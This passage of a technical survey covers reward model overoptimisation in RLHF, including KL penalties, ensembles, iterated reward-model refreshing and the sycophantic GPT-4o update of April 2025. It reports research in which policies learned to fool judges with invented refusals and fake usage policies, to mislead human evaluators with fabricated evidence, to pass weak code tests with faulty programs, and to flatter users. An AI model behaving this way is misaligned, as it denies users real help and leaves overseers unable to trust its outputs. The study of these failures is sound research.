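For reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a lower $b$ but about the same $a$. In the invented case, lowering $b$ from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak to 403 nats and raises the gain there to 2.01. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference, while using 8,000 different comparisons clearly helped.

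In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from training, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The smaller reward model's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", but out of 100 it was a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so the gold model, which stands in for the true reward, also makes mistakes.

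### What later work confirmed and revised

Researchers have repeatedly observed this rise and decline since 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithmic form is a convenient description rather than an established law.

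Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles this logarithm, which raises the best gain by only about 40%.

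The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to favor either. The evidence for the square root was stronger with larger reward models. The theory unrealistically treats the quality of each answer as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar answers. The experiments also used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the recommended number of nats may not carry over to PPO.

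Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) offer a more worrying revision in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then used GRPO to train policies on those judges' scores. Training with judges that gave a score directly produced the familiar decline, but training with judges that reasoned first produced policies that the gold judge scored very highly.

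Those policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The trick also worked with GPT-4.1 as judge, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate the reward model. Here the gold score did not start to fall, even though the answers were useless.

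### What a KL penalty prevents

A tight KL limit restricts how much worse the average answer can get. Suppose the true reward of the reference policy's answers is roughly normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in average true reward, a fact used in Aouad and colleagues' proof, and by symmetry it cannot lose more than that. At 0.02 nats, the average can fall by at most $0.2\sigma$. At 10 nats, the limit is $4.5\sigma$, which is too loose to protect against a bad update.

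Rare harms are much harder to control this way, because a dangerous answer can go from one in 10,000 responses to one in 100 with a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, points out that if the reference policy is equally likely to write two answers, the reward model alone determines which one is preferred. The penalty weakens that preference but doesn't correct it when it is mistaken.

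In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score was no better. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also found no benefit from the penalty.

Limiting how far training moves the policy can even do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with an automatic checker that accepts some cheats as well as correct answers. In one case where training was already suppressing the cheats, a strong penalty pulled the policy back towards its original mix of answers and cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

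### Why the size of the largest errors matters

Kwa and colleagues' result on "catastrophic Goodhart", described earlier, shows how a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the chance of a reward model error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers from the starting policy. A new policy that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gets the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The divergence needed for this gain shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, reaching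 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible sequence, but this failure looks unlikely for that reward model. Capping the score rules it out, although a cap can erase real differences in score between very good answers or between very bad ones.

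Light-tailed errors can still lead to ordinary overoptimisation, because errors can depend on an answer's quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but when selection is strong enough, nearly all the selected answers are mediocre, because only mediocre answers can be overrated. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

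### Distance from which policy?

In PPO and GRPO, clipping limits how quickly the policy changes by comparing it with the recent version that generated the current batch of answers. Thousands of small clipped steps can still move the policy very far from where it started. The KL penalty limits this total change by comparing the policy with a fixed reference.

The same thing happens between rounds if developers reset the reference to the latest policy. Suppose each round reaches its optimum with the same reward model and the same $\beta$. After $k$ rounds,

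$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is exactly the policy that one round would produce with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the earlier three-answer example, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ make the policy worse than the original, although no round moves it more than 0.13 nats from the one before.

Always measuring from the original model avoids this drift, but it eventually blocks good changes as well as bad ones. The reward model's accuracy depends on how far the policy has moved from the answers the reward model was trained on. If those answers came from the original policy, that is the right reference. If the developers have retrained the reward model on the latest policy's answers, resetting the reference to that policy makes more sense. Recording both distances is useful, since the distance from the previous policy also limits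 how much worse the average answer can have become in this round.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that the curve's constants stay the same, but they tested neither assumption.

### Stopping early

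The simplest alternative to a penalty is to save checkpoints of the policy at several KL divergences and keep the one people like best. This needs no change to the training code. In Gao and colleagues' curves, a checkpoint well before the peak already has most of the gain.

It is hard to know when to stop training. The training score keeps rising after actual quality has peaked, so developers need an independent measure, but Liu and colleagues' policies fooled two strong judges. People would have spotted the invented refusals at once, though they may miss subtler problems in a small sample. Stopping also ends training for every prompt at once. Coding answers may still be improving when medical answers have begun to get worse, in which case no single checkpoint is best for both.

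### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining the scores. The simplest is to take the mean. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores.

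Suppose five reward models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.0, and all score another answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4 against 1.2. Worst-case scoring gives the first answer −1.0, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it 0.68. The second answer scores 1.2 under both methods, so both rank it higher.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's set-up with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, five small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-N, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

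With PPO, these two methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy, though five models have to score every rollout instead of one.

Worst-case scoring protects the policy only if at least one reward model does not overrate the answer. Coste and colleagues' five reward models had the same pretrained base and training data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. If the annotators tended to prefer confident answers, all five models would probably learn to overrate confidence and so agree with one another.

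If the errors of five reward models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores reduces the typical error by only about 8%. Using different base models and annotators should make the errors less correlated, but mistakes that most people make would remain.

### Filtering what the reward model learns

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove misleading cues from the reward model itself. Their model, InfoRM, compresses the prompt and answer $X$ into a short list of numbers $Z$, from which it computes the score. Training aims to keep what predicts the preference label $Y$ and discard the rest:

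$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(Z;X)$$

$I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to compress. This is called an information bottleneck.

The compressed representation can also be used to limit how far the policy moves. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from the starting policy's answers in this space, while normal answers stayed close. Miao and colleagues therefore penalise that distance instead of the KL divergence. The policy can then change its wording freely as long as the features that matter for preference remain similar to those in the starting policy's answers.

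They also track the share of answers that are statistical outliers at the 1% level. If nothing has changed and the representation is roughly normal, about 1% of answers should be outliers, so a sharp rise is a signal to stop training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM consistently beat those trained with a standard reward model, and the new penalty improved them further.

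GPT-4 also identified the exploiting answers, so any exploit that GPT-4 misses could escape both the analysis and the evaluation. The bottleneck keeps any information that predicts the labels, including answer length if annotators usually preferred longer answers. An unusual answer may also be a real improvement, in which case the penalty would discourage it.

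## Refreshing the reward model and repeating the loop

Penalties, early stopping and ensembles can limit the damage from reward model errors in one round, but none adds information about the new answers the policy has learned to write. To get that information, developers need to collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them.

A reward model that was good enough in round one becomes less accurate in later rounds because the policy it scores has changed. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 50,000 comparisons for several simple writing and arithmetic tasks, then tracked their accuracy on pairs of answers from the policy in training. On most tasks accuracy fell during training, and at some points it was about 50%, no better than chance.

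New comparisons cover the answers that the policy now writes most often. In the earlier three-answer example, only 1.2% of the starting policy's pairs compare a good answer with one that cites fake trials, so 1,000 comparisons include about 12 such pairs. After training at $\beta = 0.25$, 49% do, and even 100 new comparisons would probably teach the reward model to score fake trials low. This works only if the annotators notice that the trials are fake. If they find the citations impressive, the new comparisons will make the error worse.

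The refreshed reward model is accurate on the current policy's answers, but the next round of training changes those answers again. Developers therefore have to repeat the loop.

### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

By 2022, Anthropic was refreshing its reward models about once a week, a practice described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy's answers with the other. The two reward models agreed at first but increasingly disagreed at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, and a better policy could supply more of those comparisons.

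"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a loop in which each round adds new comparisons to the old ones, trains a new reward model and restarts the policy from the original model. Because RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, the researchers collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. They also tested whether the benefit of repeating the loop came only from having more data. With datasets of equal size, annotators preferred the policy whose reward model had learned partly from later policies' answers.

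Touvron and colleagues (2023) give a similar reason for refreshing in *Llama 2*. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if its training data doesn't include answers from the newest chat model. The third of five successive chat models was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, after the team had fine-tuned it only on the best answers from the second. Later versions learned from the best answers of all earlier rounds.

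### Testing the loop in a simulation

Both companies changed many things between rounds, so their accounts can't settle which choices mattered. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, varied the choices separately in a simulation. Each round has four steps:

1. The previous round's policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold reward model picks the better answer in each pair.
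3. A new reward model, which starts from the same base model every time, learns from the comparisons.
4. PPO trains a policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps.

From the second round on, there are older comparisons, reward models and policies to reuse or discard.

| What to carry over | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Only the newest; all of them pooled; a fixed-size sample from every round |
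| Reward models | Only the newest; the average of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with their weights averaged |
| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and finished policies |

The policy was Pythia-410M, a small open model. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Most combinations ran for four rounds with eight random seeds each.

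Pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the original fine-tuned model worked best. In each round the reward model's scores came closer to the gold scores, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence, whichever way the researchers combined the comparisons.

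The source of the comparisons clearly mattered, as well as their number. In round four, a reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had 1,000 of them, the same as in round one, and the policy started from the same model, but this time the policy didn't collapse. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds did better still, probably because it gave the reward model 4,000 of them. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from every round but kept the total at 1,000, the result was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone. Developers have already paid for the old comparisons, so the only extra expense of pooling is a longer training run for the reward model.

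Combining reward models was less useful. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using the newest reward model. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round, but required scoring every rollout with several models.

The choice of starting policy mattered most. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new reward model. Policies trained on the same kind of data but restarted from the original model improved every time.

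Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to answers becoming less varied during prolonged training. A better reward model can only reinforce good answers that the policy still writes, and the reward model learns little from comparisons between near-identical bad answers. Blending the weights of the policies from the start and end of the last round gave steady improvement on average, particularly with the larger reward model, but the worst runs didn't recover. Restarting avoids the problem, but the policy has to relearn everything in each round, which limits how much it can improve.

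The study also compared the distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. They moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, even when their averages were close. Such a gap is a useful warning sign, but a close match would not prove the reward model accurate. If scores are spread symmetrically around their average, a reward model that ranks every answer backwards has the same distribution as one that ranks them all correctly.

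### How far the simulation carries

The simulation probably exaggerates both the initial problem and the benefit of refreshing. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and the simulation's first-round reward models were trained on 1,000. Its KL coefficient was 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in the *RewardBench 2* runs, so the KL penalty barely constrained the policy. A large company starts with a much better reward model and uses a much stronger penalty.

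The same gold reward model labelled the comparisons and graded the policies, and it applied the same standard throughout. Human annotators get tired and change their standards, and they may find it harder to compare answers as the policy improves. The researchers also measured average quality, so a rare harm could have become more common without affecting the results.

The advice to pool data and not to continue from a damaged policy should also apply to larger models, because the reasons for it don't depend on size. Anthropic also arrived at both practices independently. The levelling-off after three rounds is much less likely to generalize. It could reflect the limits of a tiny reward model or the small number of new labels in each round.

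### Why repetition need not settle down

It would be reassuring if the loop always converged, so that each refresh changed the reward model less than the one before. Wolf and colleagues connect this question to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they will later learn from. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the policy that results from training on a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ be the reward model's loss on that policy's answers. A reward model $\theta_S$ is stable if

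$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi(\theta_S)}(\theta)$$

so that retraining it on the answers it has produced changes nothing. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. RLHF generally fails the last condition, because a slight change in scores can lead PPO to a very different policy.

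Repeated refreshes might instead make the policy cycle, as they could with the crude reward model from an earlier section, which can detect only whether an answer sounds confident. As the policy changed, confident answers went from winning 80% of comparisons to 30%, so a refresh would change the score gap from 1.39 to −0.85. The next policy avoids sounding confident unless it is very sure. If confident answers then win 80% again, the loop is back where it began and can repeat forever.

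Pooling comparisons from the first two rounds dampens this cycle. With equal numbers from each, confident answers win 55% overall and the gap is 0.20, much smaller than in either round alone. But the gap still favours confident answers, even though people comparing the latest policy's answers mostly prefer the others. A reward model that could check facts would fit both sets of comparisons without this compromise.

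Convergence would not make the loop safe either. If a policy gives the same dull reply to every prompt, retraining may leave the reward model unchanged because there are no differing replies to compare.

### Reusing old comparisons

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried to refresh the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues, who proved that a reward model trained only on early answers can stay wrong however much data it has, reweight the old comparisons. If $\pi_0$ wrote the answers and $\pi$ is the current policy, each comparison gets the weight

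$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and moves the KL reference to the latest policy. The retraining gives more weight to response pairs that the current policy is likely to write. With exact weights and enough data, the reward model approaches the best one for the current policy.

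Reweighting needs the original policy's probabilities and at least some relevant pairs. In the three-answer example, the 12 pairs in 1,000 that compare a good answer with one citing fake trials would get about half the total weight. That might be enough, though a few labelling mistakes among them would do a lot of harm. If the starting policy had cited fake trials once in a million answers, the data would almost certainly contain no such pairs to reweight.

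In summarisation tests with a 1-billion-parameter policy, PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. OCRM raised this to 71.4% with one refresh and 73.6% with two. In a single run with more refreshes, the win rate rose to 74.9% but was levelling off. Gains on chatbot prompts were smaller, about 3 to 4 points. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided both the labels and the final judgements, but the summarisation gain remained when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced it for both.

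It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reweighting. Exact weights vary enormously for long answers, so the researchers capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power of 0.001. As a result, no pair could have more than 1.002 times its normal weight, and a pair that had become $10^{37}$ times less likely still had 92% of its normal weight. In a one-seed test, moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain. Retraining the reward model without weights might also have helped, just because the new model would make different random errors, but the reported tests do not include this comparison.

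Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, address a different symptom of a stale reward model. As training proceeds, the scores of two answers to the same prompt get closer together, which weakens the training signal. Their method, MetaRM, samples $k$ new answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to a prompt and measures how far apart their scores are:

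$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_j)|\big)$$

Each training step first makes a trial change to the reward model that increases $J$. It then works out how to reduce the loss on the old comparisons from that trial position, and applies the correction to the original parameters:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

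To first order, $\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$, so training favours reward models in which spreading out the scores of the new answers also improves the fit to the old comparisons.

The table gives the share of 100 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter policy to the model before RLHF. The remaining prompts include ties.

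| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

Human judges saw the same rise and the same decline in the last round. With 100 prompts, each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but drops on all three tasks suggest a real limit. The best round also beat standard PPO. However, Dou and colleagues did not compare it with several rounds of PPO on the original reward model, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

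$J$ does not depend on which answer has the higher score. If the reward model already ranks two new answers wrongly, widening the gap between their scores makes the mistake more harmful. The scores may also have moved closer together for a good reason, because a trained policy's answers are often closer in quality.

### Making a few new labels go further

Singhal and colleagues' method, D2PO, needs new labels but is designed to use as few as possible. The policy generates pairs of answers, the reward model labels the better answer in each pair, and the policy trains on these labels with DPO. From time to time, D2PO sends some pairs for trusted labels, usually those with the smallest gaps between the reward model's scores. The reward model trains only on the trusted labels, while the policy trains on both the trusted labels and the reward model's. The method is based on the assumption that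 learning to recognise a good answer takes fewer examples than learning to write one, so a few trusted labels can keep the reward model accurate enough to label many more pairs.

In the main tests, the trusted labels came from known scoring rules. Each task had 1,600 comparisons at the start and 1,000 to 4,000 more during training, while the reward model labelled 16,000 to 64,000 pairs. On a task that rewards using certain words, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to do as well as a policy trained directly on 300. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers also stayed steady, and sometimes rose. The benefit was unclear on arithmetic, and results were mixed on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat.

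Singhal and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own judge, so its unverified labels influenced its later judgments. Training failed to converge on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, but this version did best on the fourth. It seems safer to keep the reward model separate and to keep its own guesses out of its training data.

### Updating both models continuously

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons instead of working in rounds. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and a simulated rater chooses between two of them. The reward model learns from these choices, and the policy then learns from the updated reward model.

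Even with labels this fresh, the researchers report that earlier online methods "tank": performance rises for a while and then collapses. Using a checkpoint from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoids the worst of it but gives a weaker policy. Their solution is a small constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. When an answer $y$ competes with $y'$, the signal for reinforcing $y$ is

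$$P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

If the reward model gives $y$ a 60% chance of winning, the two answers' signals are 0.10 and −0.10 without the nudge. Adding a nudge of, for example, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ makes them 0.12 and −0.08. The nudge prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate, but the researchers do not explain why. If the answers were ordinary samples from the policy, adding a constant to every signal would not change the average update. But the algorithm draws each token from the five most likely candidates and trains partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The nudge probably stops the training against losing answers from shifting probability away from the kinds of answer the policy already writes and toward untested ones.

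The reward model is also used to choose which answers the rater compares. It has 100 small extra networks that give slightly different predictions, and the rater sees the pair on which they disagree most. For example, when a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" is more informative than comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment".

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting 9-billion-parameter policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. The projected 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons is extrapolated from fitted curves. A larger reward model simulated the rater and also judged the final policies, so the experiment can't reveal that model's mistakes. A real project would also have to wait for people to label each batch.

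This policy continued from its latest version throughout, an approach that failed for Wolf and colleagues. Their policies probably failed because they took thousands of steps against one fixed reward model with almost no penalty, and were badly damaged before the refresh. Continuing from the latest version seems reasonable if that version is undamaged. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also tested a version that pooled all comparisons and restarted both models after every 25,600 comparisons. It beat offline training but not continuous updating.

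SAVE, the self-training method of Wang and colleagues, also updates both models together but uses no new labels. The reward model's average benchmark accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.3% when it was trained alongside a 4-billion-parameter policy. It reached only 76.5% when the policy was frozen, so fresh answers from the updated policy helped a little. Simply pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave 76.1%, perhaps because the two are sometimes equally good.

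A new policy trained on the finished reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the reward model. With a different 3-billion-parameter policy, the rates were 20.2% and 17.9%. This is further evidence for restarting the policy once the reward model has improved.

SAVE could easily strengthen the error in the three-answer example. An answer citing fake trials scores 2, well above the policy's average of 0.62, so SAVE raises its score further. This answer is also the furthest from the average, so it is the first to pass the filter that removes uncertain cases.

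*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade answers against written criteria. Every five training steps, an AI agent checks recent answers and their scores for cheating, for kinds of answer the criteria miss, and for scores too close together to be useful. It can then change the criteria, how the grading model scores them, or how the scores are combined. For example, if a policy has started inventing statistics, a new criterion may lower the score only slightly, while a fixed penalty removes the incentive.

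The system tests each proposed change and the current version on the same recent answers. It adopts a change only if the change corrects the problem cases without disturbing the scores of good ones. In writing and role-play tests, this raised the policy's score by 2.1 and 4.8 points, more than the fixed and adaptive alternatives, according to all three AI judges. The trial step is a sensible safeguard for any refresh, but here an AI agent also diagnoses the problems the changes are meant to fix.

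### What keeps the loop tied to human judgement

Suppose none of the old comparisons include an answer citing fake trials, and two groups of people agree about everything except these answers, which one group likes and the other hates. Both groups would have labelled the old comparisons identically. A method that uses only those comparisons and unlabelled new answers must therefore produce the same reward model for both groups, and it will be wrong for one of them. Pretraining may make the right guess more likely, but if the guess is wrong, nothing in the loop can correct it.

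| Work | New labels on the current policy's answers | What decides which new answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 1,000 per round | A gold reward model |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | 64 per batch | A simulated rater |
| Singhal and colleagues | 500 to 4,000 during training | Trusted labels, and a reward model trained on them |
| Ackermann and colleagues | None | A reward model trained on reweighted old comparisons |
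| Dou and colleagues | None | A reward model trained on old comparisons |
| Wang and colleagues | None | The reward model's own scores |
| Li and colleagues | None | An AI judge, with criteria that an AI agent revises |

The label-free methods can still help, because a reward model rarely learns everything its original comparisons contain. A capable AI judge also adds outside knowledge and may detect an invented statistic that a hurried annotator would miss. But the policy can learn to exploit the judge, as Liu and colleagues' policies did with invented refusals. Small errors can also grow unnoticed over several label-free updates in a row.

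Even when people label new answers, a random sample is unlikely to include rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, 1,000 new comparisons of two answers each have only an 18% chance of containing one. Developers need to look for such answers deliberately, by writing risky prompts and reading the answers that the reward model scores highest.

It therefore makes sense to split the labelling budget among several kinds of pairs. Pairs on which several reward models disagree improve the reward model most per label, but they are unusually hard, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy in general. Developers can measure how stale the old reward model has become by scoring a few hundred randomly chosen pairs with it before using them for training. If its accuracy has barely fallen since the last round, more of the budget can go to prompts where a mistake would be serious, such as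 questions about drug overdoses.

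## Deciding whether a round was a real and safe improvement

At the end of a round, the developers must decide whether to keep the new policy. The training score is little help because it can keep rising while the policy gets worse, as it did in Lai and colleagues' experiment. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the same reward model scores the answers. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls this a problem of measurement, not of generalisation.

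Meta ran into this problem with a model that plays user-created characters for millions of people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model. Meta tested each release with a week-long A/B test, which gives the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another. On user traffic, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. On internal test traffic, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the number of people engaging hardly changed, and those who engaged used the product 2.9% less.

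Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. They ranked 72–74% of pairs correctly in the newest batch of comparisons they were trained on, but only 56–62% in the next batch. The product was changing too, so the policy's new answers may not explain the whole drop.

### Evidence from outside training

The most direct evidence is a fresh human comparison, in which people judge the old and new policies' answers to new prompts, shown in random order and without saying which is which. But the reward model learned from people's choices, so the people judging the round may miss the same flaws that it fails to penalize.

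In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the policy's answers, although it was hardly more accurate. On questions that both the old and new policies got wrong, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The policy had learned to support wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. This is one study of small models, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But extra time may not correct some human preferences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering,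 agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

A language model that played no part in training can judge far more answers than people can. It is most useful if its developers used different data and instructions from those behind the reward model. Meta checked its results with a second reward model that reads both answers together, but this model was trained on the same comparisons, so it could easily repeat their mistakes. Judges that share written instructions can also share mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that training on an AI judge's scores can amplify sycophancy if the judge's criteria equate being supportive with agreeing. A second judge with the same criteria would probably also give high scores to the sycophantic answers.

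Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. This is more reassuring for ordinary fine-tuning than for RLHF, where training pushes the policy towards the reward model's blind spots, which the judge may share.

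Flattery doesn't affect the results of answer keys or programs that check code, but these checks cover only part of what a policy does, and a policy can game a weak one. In a programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the policy earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write faulty programs that also passed the tests evaluators wrote. Developers should therefore judge a round with harder checks than the ones used in training.

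Tests for specific harms can catch a change that an average hides, but only if someone thought of the harm beforehand. Their results also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its willingness to seek unnecessary power or resources did not measurably change. With reasoning switched off, it gave acceptable answers to questions testing for this behaviour about 30 percentage points less often. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. It therefore makes sense to test every setting users will get and to include ordinary-looking requests.

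### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. In an example that Lambert reproduces, it warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

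OpenAI gave a short explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update brought together changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

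The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so part of this evidence was the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A policy trained to earn approval will probably earn it in such a test, whether or not its advice is good.

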